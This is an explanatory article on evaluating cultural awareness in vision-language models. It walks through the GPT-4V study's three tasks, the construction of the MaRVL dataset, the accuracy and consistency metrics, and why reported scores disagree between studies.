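# Testing cultural awareness in vision-language models with caption classification, pairwise captioning and culture tag selection

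## The three tests and the ideas behind them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and produces text, or a score for how well an image and a text match. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search for pictures and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. Most developers build and test these models in English first, so researchers have begun to check how well they handle festivals, dishes, clothes and houses from outside the English-speaking world. *Exploring Visual Culture Awareness in GPT-4V*, a short study by Cao, Li and colleagues (February 2024), does this with three tasks. In caption classification, the model judges whether a sentence is true of two images. In pairwise captioning, it writes one sentence about a given concept in two images. In culture tag selection, it picks the culture the images come from out of a fixed list.

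OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) lists several later families of open models, including Qwen 3-VL, LLaMA 4 and Gemma 3. Cao and colleagues also call their study work in progress. Its scores are therefore mostly of historical interest, but its tests still work with any model that accepts two pictures and a prompt.

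### Why a model may know some places better than others

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a modern VLM into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A connecting mechanism lets the language model draw on the image's numbers as it writes, so that the probability of a whole answer $t_1, \dots, t_n$ about an image $v$ is

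$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v).$$

Other models do not generate text. CLIP, an influential example from 2021, uses one encoder for images and another for texts, and outputs a score for how similar the two encodings are. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to give matching images and texts higher scores than mismatched ones.

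Both kinds of model learn what a picture shows largely from the words paired with similar pictures. If few web pages pair a photograph of some ceremony with its name, the model has little to learn the name from. The web's captions come from a small part of the world. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, took English captions about 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, from three large training collections, and used a language model to work out which country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48.0% of the samples, African countries 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. A country's share rose with its economic output (a correlation of 0.82). The shares also depend heavily on the language of the captions. In one collection's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%.

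Such counts cover only captions that mention a place, and people may name a place more readily when they are travelling than when they photograph their own street. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, matched place names in five collections and found a similar link with national income (a mean correlation of 0.78). The United States came first in four of the five. Iceland came first in the other, which is hard to explain by wealth alone. So the exact percentages may be somewhat off, though the general slant is hard to doubt.

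An experiment at Google DeepMind provides evidence that this slant does damage. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained the same CLIP-style model on different selections of web data, with equal computing power. One version learned only from English image-text pairs, and another learned from pairs from the whole world, with the texts machine-translated into English. On photographs of landmarks from 84 countries, the English-only version named 43.8% correctly and the worldwide version 49.5%. The errors had a pattern, too. For example, the English-only version labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. But on ImageNet, a standard test whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, the English-only version did better, with 70.4% against 68.2%. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would therefore have preferred the version that was worse at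 recognising landmarks from around the world.

Even without a language filter, a web collection has few pictures of things that are rare on the web. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, report that each of seven under-represented languages, including Swahili, makes up between 0.001% and 0.267% of their web collection. When they increased the collection from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion with the same amount of training compute, results on the usual Western-centred tests barely changed, but accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% on a test of guessing where photographs of household objects come from. This is likely because rare things appear often enough to learn only in an enormous collection. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports more generally that each equal gain in accuracy on a concept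 requires multiplying the number of training examples of that concept.

The link is harder to establish for commercial chat models because companies seldom disclose their training data. A small pilot in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4V, assigned Western museum pieces to the right style and period 67.9% of the time and Indian ones 60.3% of the time. This gap could come from skewed training data or from the 84 Western objects happening to be easier.

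### Stand-ins for culture

Researchers cannot score a model on culture directly, because nobody has a definition of culture that yields right and wrong answers. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) read more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none of them explicitly defined the word. The papers instead used what the survey calls proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for culture. A proxy can be demographic, picking out a group of people by country, language, religion or age, or semantic, picking out an area of life such as food, kinship or etiquette. A study normally combines one of each, such as the festivals (semantic) of a particular country (demographic).

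Proxies make testing possible, but they limit how much of a culture a test can capture. Adilazuarda and colleagues borrow a distinction from anthropology between thin description, which records from outside what a group does, and thick description, which includes the group's own account of why. A photograph with a label is a very thin description because it leaves out that account. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers from before and after that work, and still found that dataset builders rely on coarse proxies much more than on frameworks from social science.

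Cao and colleagues use language as their demographic proxy for culture. Their pictures come from MaRVL, a 2021 dataset for which native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and images. The proxy is rough. For example, the test gives one label to all Swahili speakers, who include Christians and Muslims in cities and villages across several East African countries.

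Manea and Libovický describe a further difficulty, a conflict between the goals of language neutrality and cultural awareness. A language-neutral model treats the same thing in the same way whatever the language. Cultural awareness sometimes requires the opposite, since a dog suggests loyalty in one place and an insult in another. Neutrality is fairly easy to test, because a researcher can keep the images, translate the text and compare the scores. A test of cultural awareness needs different images and texts for each culture, so a lower score in Tamil than in Turkish may only mean that the Tamil items were harder.

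### Alignment, probes and chance

In this field, "alignment" usually means image-text alignment, a model's ability to tell which text is true of which image, rather than whether an AI system shares human values. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, distinguish an internal sense, in which the numbers representing a picture are close to those representing its description, from a behavioural sense, in which the model's answers fit the picture. Shown a green apple on a table, a badly aligned model might miss the apple, call it red, or report it floating in the air. Cao and colleagues could test only the behavioural sense because they could send pictures to GPT-4V and read its replies but could not look inside it.

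One cause of such errors that matters for culture is the text a model was trained on. Shu and colleagues describe a model that is shown a picture of a green tomato and calls it red, because its language component was trained on so much text about ripe tomatoes. In the same way, a model trained on a lot of text about white wedding dresses could misdescribe a photograph of a bride in red, even if its visual encoder registers the colour correctly.

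A probe is a task built to reveal one ability of a model, not to be useful in itself. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022), which uses the term in an older, stricter sense, a probing task is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representation of a sentence, for instance to recover whether its subject is singular or plural. The task must be so narrow and easy that success has only one explanation. Cao and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a prompt and a reply. Two of their tasks are what Adilazuarda and colleagues call discriminative (the model chooses from given answers), and pairwise captioning is generative (the model writes its own). None of the three is as narrow as the stricter sense requires. To judge a Swahili sentence about a festival, a model must read Swahili, recognise objects, follow the instructions and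 perhaps know the festival, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps.

Zero-shot testing means that the model gets no training on the task and no worked examples in the prompt. Computer-vision researchers first used the term for recognising categories of object that were absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, extended it to whole datasets the model had not been trained on. With a closed model, researchers have to assume that a dataset was absent from training. Cao and colleagues raise the possibility that OpenAI had trained GPT-4V on MaRVL, so they planned to add results from open models in a later version.

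Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would produce. A model that picks at random is right on average half the time with two possible answers and 20% of the time with five. The Chinese part of caption classification has 1,012 two-answer items. If the items were independent of one another, a model guessing at random would score between about 47% and 53% in 19 runs out of 20, so a score of 52% would not show that a model does better than guessing. A model could also guess by giving the same answer every time. Its accuracy would then be the share of items with that answer, so 50% and 20% are fair baselines for this strategy only if each answer is correct equally often.

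Free writing has no chance level, and automatic scoring works badly for it. The common measures count overlaps with a reference text, and Manea and Libovický point out that the scales of these measures differ between languages. Cao and colleagues therefore used human raters to score the captions.

### Three questions and one pair of photographs

According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work on GPT-4V and culture consisted of a few worked cases, mostly weddings, with no scores. They wanted a more systematic evaluation, so they used three tests. Caption classification tests whether the model's understanding of language matches its understanding of images. Pairwise captioning tests whether it can pick out fine cultural detail in a picture and describe it well. Culture tag selection is meant to test whether it can connect what is visible in a picture to a broader culture.

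Two photographs for the concept Good Friday, which Cao and colleagues reprint from the Swahili part of MaRVL, show how the tasks differ. In the left one, a person carries a cross with a crowd walking behind. In the right one, worshippers hold a religious book during a service. The photographs, the concept and the Swahili caption are real. The model's replies below are invented for illustration, except those taken from the study's Chinese examples.

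In caption classification, the model receives both photographs, the name of the concept and a sentence in Swahili. The sentence describes believers with a religious book at the Good Friday service in the right picture and a person carrying a cross, followed by others, in the left. The prompt, also in Swahili, instructs the model to decide whether the sentence describes the concept correctly in the two pictures and to answer "true" or "false", followed by a short explanation. The right answer here is "true", but it would be "false" if the sentence put the cross in both pictures. In a Chinese example from the study, GPT-4V rejected a sentence about hanging lanterns, explaining that one picture showed a full moon and the other a mooncake. Only the true-or-false answer is scored, so a model can earn the point with a poor explanation.

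In pairwise captioning, the model receives only the two photographs and the words "Good Friday", and has to write one sentence in Swahili that describes the concept in both. It might write, "In the first picture a man carries a cross through the street to mark Good Friday, and in the second worshippers follow the service from their prayer books." A vaguer caption, saying that both pictures show a group of people, would be equally true, so the raters, who are native speakers of the language, mark correctness and cultural relevance separately and also say whether they prefer the model's caption or the one from MaRVL. For a pair on the Qixi Festival, a Chinese celebration of romance, GPT-4V described a romantically decorated room in one picture and people releasing sky lanterns in the other.

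Culture tag selection also removes the name of the concept. The model receives the photographs and chooses one of five tags (Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish). The prompt is in English, because a prompt in Swahili would hint at the answer. "Swahili" counts as correct because Swahili speakers supplied the pictures. Christians in Indonesia and Tamil Nadu also observe Good Friday with crosses and prayer books, so recognising the festival is not enough to identify the culture. The model has to rely on other details in the photographs, such as faces, clothes, a street or the lettering on a book.

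## How the images and captions are collected

All three tasks use MaRVL, so its peculiarities affect all three scores. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built. Unlike MaRVL, two-thirds of the benchmarks that Manea and Libovický reviewed rely on translation, so they often use pictures chosen for an English test.

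Many of those pictures trace back to ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Liu and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's most-used version have Wikipedia articles in 30 languages or fewer. Many categories, including 147 kinds of dog, are also narrower than the words people normally use. How specific those everyday words are varies between cultures. For example, Tzeltal Maya speakers use more specific names for plants than American undergraduates do.

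### Native speakers choose the concepts and pictures

Liu and colleagues worked in five phases and chose the languages first. They wanted languages that differed in family, region and script, and they included two with few digital resources (Tamil and Swahili). Each language also needed enough speakers for the team to find workers online.

To keep the five parts of the dataset comparable, they then chose a shared list of topics from the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a collaborative database of vocabulary from languages around the world. From its 22 chapters they kept 18 semantic fields, or areas of meaning, that cover concrete objects and events: birds, mammals, food, drink, clothing, house interiors, house exteriors, flowers, fruit, vegetables, agriculture, tools, sport, celebrations, education, musical instruments, visual arts and religion.

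In the third phase, five native speakers of each language chose concepts for these fields. For every field, each speaker supplied links to Wikipedia articles on five to ten things in their culture, at ten pence a link. Liu and colleagues kept only concepts named by at least two of the five speakers, and took the top five in each field, or more if there was a tie. This gave between 86 and 96 concepts per language. Because the question was open-ended, even two speakers were unlikely to agree by accident, and 72.4% of the concepts had three votes or more.

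Next, two native speakers per language searched the web for 12 photographs of each concept. The photographs had to show something commonly found among speakers of the language and be visually busy, for instance by showing several examples of the thing or somebody using it. Liu and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than eight usable photographs, which cut the total from 454 concepts to 429. Swahili lost 10 of its 88 concepts and Chinese lost none. Pictures of the same concept can look different across languages. For example, all five parts include basketball, but the players and courts vary.

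### Eight photographs and one sentence

For the last phase, Liu and colleagues hired two to four professional translators per language to write the captions. They largely followed the procedure behind NLVR2, an English dataset that Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, built from 107,292 pairings of a sentence with two web photographs. NLVR2's pictures show 124 ImageNet categories, such as acorns, pugs and water buffalo. The captioning procedure has three steps:

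1. Eight photographs of one concept, drawn at random, form four random pairs.
2. The writer picks two of the pairs and writes a sentence about the concept that is true of both of them and false of the other two.
3. The sentence goes with each pair in turn, which makes four test items, two with the answer "true" and two with the answer "false".

One Chinese caption in MaRVL, for the concept "drum", states that the two pictures show more than five people in total playing drums and that the drums are of different kinds. The table shows how this caption could be true for some of four imaginary image pairs and false for the others.

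| Left picture | Right picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six dancers with waist drums | One man at a large standing drum | True |
| Five members of a marching band with snare drums | Two women with hand drums | True |
| Two men at large standing drums | One child with a hand drum | False (only three people) |
| Eight dancers with waist drums | Four dancers with waist drums | False (same kind of drum) |

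Suppose that a model reads the sentence but ignores the pictures. It then has no reason to treat the four items differently. If it answers "true" every time it gets two right, and if it answers "false" every time it also gets two right. For every sentence $s$ with a complete set of four,

$$P(\text{true} \mid s) = \frac{2}{4} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

So the wording gives nothing away, even if the sentence makes a claim that sounds far-fetched. Without this rule, writers might produce odd-sounding sentences whenever they needed a false one, and a model could learn to spot them. Suhr and colleagues tested the rule by training a model on NLVR2's sentences alone. It scored 51.1% on one of their test sets, exactly what a model would score by always answering "true". (The figure is slightly above half because they had removed some items whose labels people disagreed about.)

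The rule does not do the same for the pictures. Suhr and colleagues let writers choose which pairs to make true, because a random choice might leave a writer with no possible sentence. Suhr and Artzi (2019) followed up in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* by looking at 33,866 pairs of photographs that appear twice in the training data with different sentences. If the labels were random, half of these pairs would have the same label both times, but 62.8% did. This is probably because writers prefer to make the two most similar pairs true, since one sentence easily fits both.

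A model could exploit this by learning what kind of pair tends to be "true" and ignoring the sentence. Suhr and Artzi therefore retested two models using only the pairs that appear once with each label, where this shortcut cannot work. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the models had hardly used it. MaRVL's translators wrote under much the same rule, so its pictures may have a similar bias. But MaRVL is only a test set, so a model would have to learn the bias from NLVR2 or from a leaked copy of MaRVL.

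### Size and quality

A second group of native speakers labelled every item without seeing the writer's answer. When they disagreed with the writer, they explained why, and the writer revised the item. The finished dataset has 5,670 items, made from 1,411 captions and 4,914 photographs. Liu and colleagues had planned four captions for each of the 429 concepts, or 1,716 in total. Writers could skip a set of photographs they found too hard, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

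Two new people per language then labelled a random sample of 200 items. Their answers matched the official ones 96.0% of the time on average, ranging from 93.0% for Swahili to 98.0% for Tamil. People score about the same on NLVR2. So a few per cent of the labels are probably wrong or debatable, and a gap of two or three points between two very strong models would be hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far several people agree beyond what luck would produce. It is

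$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs of raters who give an item the same label, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if everybody labelled at random in the overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. Half of MaRVL's labels are "true", so $P_e$ is about 0.5. The lowest kappa for any of the five languages is 0.887, again for Swahili, which means that two raters gave the same label about 94% of the time. This is very good, but it only concerns whether a sentence fits two pictures. Three people can agree perfectly about the number of drummers in a photograph that no Chinese person would consider typical.

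Liu and colleagues report that 21.1% of the concepts are missing from the English WordNet, as evidence that the collection goes beyond the usual English concepts. The missing concepts include Turkish oil wrestling, the *siheyuan* (a Chinese house built around a courtyard) and the *dosa* (a South Indian pancake). The share is 30.2% for Tamil and 8.0% for Swahili. The measure is crude because a thing can have an English name and still look different, or matter more, in another place.

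The dataset has several limitations, most of which Liu and colleagues list. Each language had so few caption writers that one person's habits can shape a large part of the test. The researchers did not speak all of the languages natively. They linked every concept to a Wikipedia article, and some concepts may have no article in a language with a small Wikipedia. About five concepts per field is also a small sample of a country's food, for example. The researchers used two websites to recruit the people who chose concepts and pictures, and the workers from one site lived mostly in North America and Western Europe. Some of what MaRVL shows of everyday life in Indonesia or Turkey may therefore come from people who had moved away.

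### Everyday things and contrasting captions

Liu and colleagues told the people who named concepts, more than once, to choose common and popular things and avoid unusual items of heritage, tradition or folklore. Manea and Libovický warn that showing a region only through traditional imagery can leave out its modern life, and a test full of temples and costumes would reward a model for knowing stereotypes. But people in many countries share the same common things. Cao and colleagues give the example of the carrot, which is one of the Chinese concepts but has no particular connection with China. MaRVL's concepts have Wikipedia articles in more languages than ImageNet's do, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because they are more basic and so are familiar to neighbouring cultures. This makes MaRVL a fairer sample of daily life around the world, but many of its items test little that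 is specific to any one culture.

The captioning rule makes this worse. All eight photographs in a set show the same concept and were chosen by people from the same culture, so their cultural content is mostly shared. A sentence saying that people are observing Good Friday might well be true of all four pairs, in which case the writer could not use it. The pairs more often differ in numbers, positions, or whether a person is present. The photographs also had to be busy, because Suhr and colleagues had designed NLVR2 to test reasoning about counts, comparisons and relations.

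For example, the caption for a Chinese pair on the concept of a dining room states that there is nobody in the room in either picture. When asked to describe the same pair, GPT-4V wrote that one room was modern with a view of the city and the other was in a traditional Chinese style. Cao and colleagues observe that many MaRVL captions merely describe differences between the pictures, and they therefore doubt that the annotation is reliable. That seems a little unfair to the translators, who had to write sentences that separate pairs of pictures and did so accurately.

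Some captions require cultural knowledge. One Chinese caption can only be judged by someone who knows that a mandarin duck pot is a hotpot with two compartments, and a Turkish one mentions animals with horns decorated for Eid al-Adha. Other captions don't require such knowledge, and this mixture creates a problem for each of the three tasks. In caption classification, a model can earn points for recognizing that a room is empty. In pairwise captioning, raters compare the model's description with a human caption written for a different purpose. In culture tag selection, a photograph of carrots may contain no clue to the right answer, and Cao and colleagues asked native speakers to remove image-caption pairs like this before running the task.

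### Generated pictures and encyclopedia entries

Researchers who want more control over the cultural content can make the pictures themselves. For *MiSCHiEF*, Banerjee, Madi and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write pairs of captions that differ in one cultural item, such as whether a person is wearing kente cloth (a West African textile) or a poncho. An image generator drew a picture for the first caption, then edited it to fit the second while keeping the rest of the scene. The researchers checked the results by hand for cultural accuracy, allowed one more attempt at a faulty edit, and ended up with 279 cultural pairs. The two pictures in each pair are distinguished by the cultural item, which MaRVL's rule tends to prevent.

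Because the images are generated, a picture of kente cloth may show the wrong pattern. A model that correctly rejects the caption then loses a point. Banerjee and colleagues checked a subset of the items and judged that people could solve them, but they lacked the resources for a full evaluation with reviewers from varied cultural backgrounds.

Generated pictures can misrepresent a culture, at least with older generators. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, had people from Southeast Asia rate pictures of the region's food, landmarks and traditions for correctness on a three-point scale. Real photographs scored close to 3. The best of four generators scored 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, and the researchers advised against using generated pictures in culturally sensitive contexts. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a collection of human judgements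 on 3,637 generated pictures, reports that generators failed to meet cultural expectations 44% of the time across ten countries. The usual automatic quality scores also agreed poorly with the human judgements, so test-makers cannot easily rely on software to check the pictures.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a newer generator. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make all 4,916 of their pictures of everyday things from 16 regions. To check whether this distorted their results, they found a real photograph for each of 100 cultural facts and gave three vision-language models the same questions with both kinds of picture. The models averaged 76.3% on the real photographs and 74.7% on the generated ones, but only 55.0% on pictures from the previous version of the generator. The earlier warnings may therefore be partly out of date, and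 any such check holds only for the generator tested.

The check is also small. With 100 questions, a gap of 1.7 points amounts to one or two questions per model, and the true gap could be several points in either direction. More importantly, the check measures whether models do equally well on the two kinds of picture, not whether the pictures are authentic. A generated picture that exaggerates a stereotype could be easier to recognise than an ordinary photograph, which could hide errors elsewhere. When three research assistants inspected 500 of the generated pictures, a majority rejected 27 of them (5.4%), including a landscape too generic to be the Azerbaijani town of Qabala. The assistants could look up unfamiliar things online, but they may have missed mistakes that a local person would notice. Tan and colleagues caution that generated pictures may "flatten" cultural nuance by showing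 a generic version of something that varies from place to place.

Another option is to keep real photographs and take the concepts from a reference work. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* for CulturalBind, a test with 1,090 concepts and 3,216 photographs. They drew the concepts from two earlier datasets, the larger of which comes from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The language model GPT-5.2 removed photographs that showed the concept's name as text and kept those that fitted the Wikipedia summary. The researchers then inspected most of the remaining photographs by hand. GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions from the Wikipedia articles, so each question has a documented answer. MaRVL has nothing similar, because its captions only describe the pictures.

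This method reproduces the encyclopedia's gaps in the test. CulturalBind has 199 concepts from Eastern Asia but only 65 from its three African regions combined, a shortage Nikandrou and colleagues attribute to thin coverage of Africa in Wikidata and Wikipedia. Food and drink make up nearly 40% of the concepts. Selecting photographs by their fit with a Wikipedia summary may also remove genuine but unusual examples, such as a regional version of a dish. MaRVL depends on Wikipedia too, but native speakers thought of its concepts first and could write down a name when no article existed.

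## Caption classification on image pairs

For caption classification, Cao and colleagues ran GPT-4V on all 5,670 items in MaRVL. They asked the model whether the sentence correctly describes the concept in the two pictures, and required it to answer true or false first and then explain.

A model that follows this format gives its answer before writing any reasoning, so the explanation comes too late to correct a mistake.

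### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy treats each item separately. Because almost every MaRVL sentence comes with four pairs of photographs, a stricter measure is also possible. Liu and colleagues define consistency as the share of sentences that a model judges correctly on every pair they come with. Suppose there are $N$ sentences with four pairs each, and let $x_{si}$ be 1 if the model is right about sentence $s$ on pair $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. Then

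$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{4} x_{si}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\prod_{i=1}^{4} x_{si}.$$

Because the score is a product, a single mistake on any of a sentence's four pairs gives that sentence a score of zero. A model that guesses at random gets all four pairs right $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ of the time, or about 6%. A model that always answers "true" has a consistency of zero, because it is wrong on two pairs of every sentence. If a model is right 67% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency is $0.67^4$, or about 20%.

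Errors need not be independent, though, and the table shows how much this can matter.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 6% |
| Always answers "true" | 50% | 0% |
| Is right 67% of the time, with independent errors | 67% | 20% |
| Understands 34% of the sentences fully and answers "true" to all the rest | 67% | 34% |
| Gets exactly one pair wrong for every sentence | 75% | 0% |

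A model with accuracy $a$ can have any consistency from $\max(0, 4a-3)$ to $a$. The upper end is unrealistic, because the model would have to be wrong on all four pairs of every sentence it failed on. A model with 67% accuracy might therefore fully understand a third of the sentences or none of them. A person who understands a sentence can normally tell which pictures it fits, so consistency seems closer to what the test is meant to measure. Most later studies have still dropped it. Cao and colleagues, for example, report only accuracy.

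### The first scores

Liu and colleagues reported the first MaRVL scores in 2021 for two models, mUNITER and xUNITER. Both are multilingual versions of UNITER, which takes in a sentence together with numerical descriptions of the objects that a separate detector has found in a picture. The models learned to connect words with pictures from English captions only, and learned other languages from text without pictures. Liu and colleagues then trained both on NLVR2, the English dataset with the same task, and tested them on MaRVL. They call this zero-shot testing, meaning only that the models had no training on the task in MaRVL's five languages.

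The two models did fairly well in English. On NLVR2, mUNITER had 73.2% accuracy and 37.7% consistency, and xUNITER had 72.8% and 35.6%. On MaRVL, mUNITER fell to 54.0% and 5.7%, and xUNITER to 56.1% and 7.3%.

The accuracies suggest that the models still did slightly better than guessing, but the consistencies look worse. In English, independent errors at mUNITER's accuracy would give a consistency of about 29%. The actual figure is higher, so its errors clustered on difficult sentences, as a person's would. On MaRVL, independent errors would give about 8.5%, but mUNITER scored below the 6% expected from guessing. In Tamil, its accuracy was 52.2% and its consistency 2.3%, so guessing would have got more sentences right on all four pairs. mUNITER probably often gave the same answer to all four pairs, which would mean that it judged the sentence with little regard to the pictures.

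Language caused part of the models' difficulty. Machine-translating the test sentences into English, a setup called translate-test, raised mUNITER to 63.5% accuracy and 18.4% consistency, and xUNITER to 64.4% and 17.9%. Five English-only models scored between 62.1% and 64.5% accuracy. All seven did best on the Turkish part of the dataset, although people find the Turkish items no easier than the Tamil ones. Even with English sentences, the models stayed roughly 10 points below their NLVR2 scores.

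Liu and colleagues used the Chinese part of MaRVL to separate the effects of language and unfamiliar concepts on accuracy. They first replaced the machine translations into English with human ones, since machine translation can introduce errors. This improved six of the seven models by 1 to 4 points. With the human translations, mUNITER scored 61.3% and xUNITER 64.4%, compared with 72.2% and 73.0% on a sample of 1,000 NLVR2 items. Because both tests were in good English, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap of about 10 points to unfamiliar concepts in the pictures and sentences. To measure the effect of language, they had the NLVR2 sample's 250 sentences translated into Chinese and kept the same pictures. Accuracy fell by about 16 points, to 56.2% for mUNITER and 57.1% for xUNITER.

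The 10-point loss reflects unfamiliar concepts along with every other difference between the datasets, including the style of the photographs and the habits of the caption writers. The models had also trained on NLVR2 and on nothing like MaRVL. The two losses aren't additive either. If they were, a model that scored 73% in English would score 47% on the Chinese items, which is below chance. mUNITER actually scored 56.8% on the original Chinese items, slightly better than on NLVR2 sentences in Chinese. The switch to Chinese had already brought the model close to guessing, so unfamiliar concepts had little room to lower its score further. A MaRVL score in the low fifties is therefore poor evidence for or against cultural knowledge, because a model that can't interpret the sentence can't apply any such knowledge it has.

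Researchers can recover much of the accuracy lost when the language changes without using new images. Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer*, started with BridgeTower, an English model that scored 81.8% on NLVR2 after training on it. They trained a multilingual text encoder to represent a sentence in another language the same way BridgeTower's own encoder represents the English version, then replaced BridgeTower's encoder with it. On MaRVL, where always choosing the more common answer scores 50.3%, the model scored 55.7% with an encoder trained this way only on English text and 69.5% with one trained on machine translations of NLVR2's sentences.

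The model's visual part was the same in both cases, so nearly 14 points came from better handling of language. The remaining 12-point gap to English is close to the gap Liu and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar concepts, and the same doubts apply to it. Manea and Libovický caution that such models are no longer state of the art and that their findings may not apply to large generative models.

### Two scores for GPT-4V

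In Cao and colleagues' test, GPT-4V judged 71.8% of the Chinese items correctly, 69.1% of the Turkish, 65.2% of the Indonesian, 64.8% of the Swahili and 63.0% of the Tamil. They report an average of 67.4%, but the five figures average 66.8% (or 66.6% when weighted by number of items), so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. With between 1,012 and 1,242 items per language, the order of the last three languages could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Chinese and Tamil is too large to be chance.

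In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier average is 58.9%, from xUNITER with an additional training method. They conclude that GPT-4V is a substantial improvement, but the comparison is uneven. The older models had trained on thousands of English examples of exactly this task. GPT-4V had no known training on it, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that it had seen MaRVL. GPT-4V was also a far more capable general model. If Cao and colleagues' figures are right, BridgeTower with its new text encoder had a higher average than GPT-4V.

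But there is reason to doubt that these results measure what GPT-4V could do. Song, Khanuja and Neubig (2024), in *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It*, ran the same version of the model, gpt-4-vision-preview, on the same dataset, and it scored 82.1%.

| Language | xUNITER (2021) | GPT-4V, Cao and colleagues | GPT-4V, Song and colleagues | The same, with sentences machine-translated into English | People |
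|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 55.0% | 71.8% | 83.2% | 78.4% | 95.5% |
| Indonesian | 57.1% | 65.2% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 96.3% |
| Swahili | 55.5% | 64.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% | 93.0% |
| Tamil | 55.1% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 70.2% | 98.0% |
| Turkish | 58.0% | 69.1% | 87.1% | 78.2% | 97.0% |
| Average | 56.1% | 66.8% | 82.1% | 76.1% | 96.0% |

The gap between the two GPT-4V runs ranges from 11 points in Chinese to 18 in Turkish. A gap this large over thousands of items cannot be due to chance. It is also larger than any difference between languages within either study, so how the researchers ran the test affected the scores more than the language did.

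Cao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is weak in languages with few digital resources, while Song and colleagues conclude that it performs about equally well in English and in other languages. The second conclusion is better supported because Song and colleagues also tested the model on NLVR2 in English, where it scored 81.4%. Cao and colleagues had no English score for comparison, so the 63.0% in Tamil might reflect a weakness in Tamil or a set-up that would have produced a low score in English too.

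The claim of equal performance needs some qualification, because an average that matches English can hide differences between languages. In both studies, scores are highest for Chinese and Turkish and lowest for Tamil, and the gap between the best and worst language is nearly the same (8.8 points in one and 8.5 in the other). Turkish may score high because its sentences are easier, as every model in the 2021 translate-test also did best on it. Sentence difficulty explains the low Tamil scores less well, because GPT-4V did worst on the Tamil items even though people find them the easiest.

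### The wording of the prompt

The instructions may be one cause of the disagreement. The Chinese version of Cao and colleagues' prompt adds, in brackets, that only the description of the concept needs to be correct. They wanted to direct the model's attention to cultural content, and the wording resembles the brief for MaRVL's caption writers, who had to centre each sentence on the concept. But MaRVL's official answer is "false" if any part of the sentence is wrong.

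For example, the Chinese caption says that more than five people are playing different kinds of drum, but the imaginary pair of pictures shows only three players, so the official answer is "false". A model that follows the bracketed instruction could reason that the concept is "drum", that the caption describes the drums correctly, and that the number of people is irrelevant. It would then answer "true" and be marked wrong because it followed the instruction.

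Details about positions and bystanders can cause the same problem. One Swahili caption in MaRVL describes several people wearing a *leso*, a printed cloth that Liu and colleagues translate as "handkerchief", in one picture and the cloth without people in the other. MaRVL labels the caption "false" for one pair of pictures. But every picture in the set shows a *leso*, so a model that checks only for the cloth may label the caption "true". Many MaRVL captions depend on details like these.

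A lenient reading would produce errors in one direction only, with "false" items judged "true". Half the items are false. If GPT-4V were right on 82% of both true and false items under a strict reading, its accuracy on the false items would have to fall to about 52% under a lenient one to bring the average down to 67%. That drop is large but not absurd, given how many captions depend on numbers and positions.

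Nobody has tested this explanation. Separate scores for true and false items would do much to settle it, but Cao and colleagues do not report them. The one reply they print counts slightly against it, since GPT-4V rejected a sentence because the hanging lanterns were missing from the pictures. The model evidently did not accept every detail without checking, unless it treated the lanterns as part of the concept.

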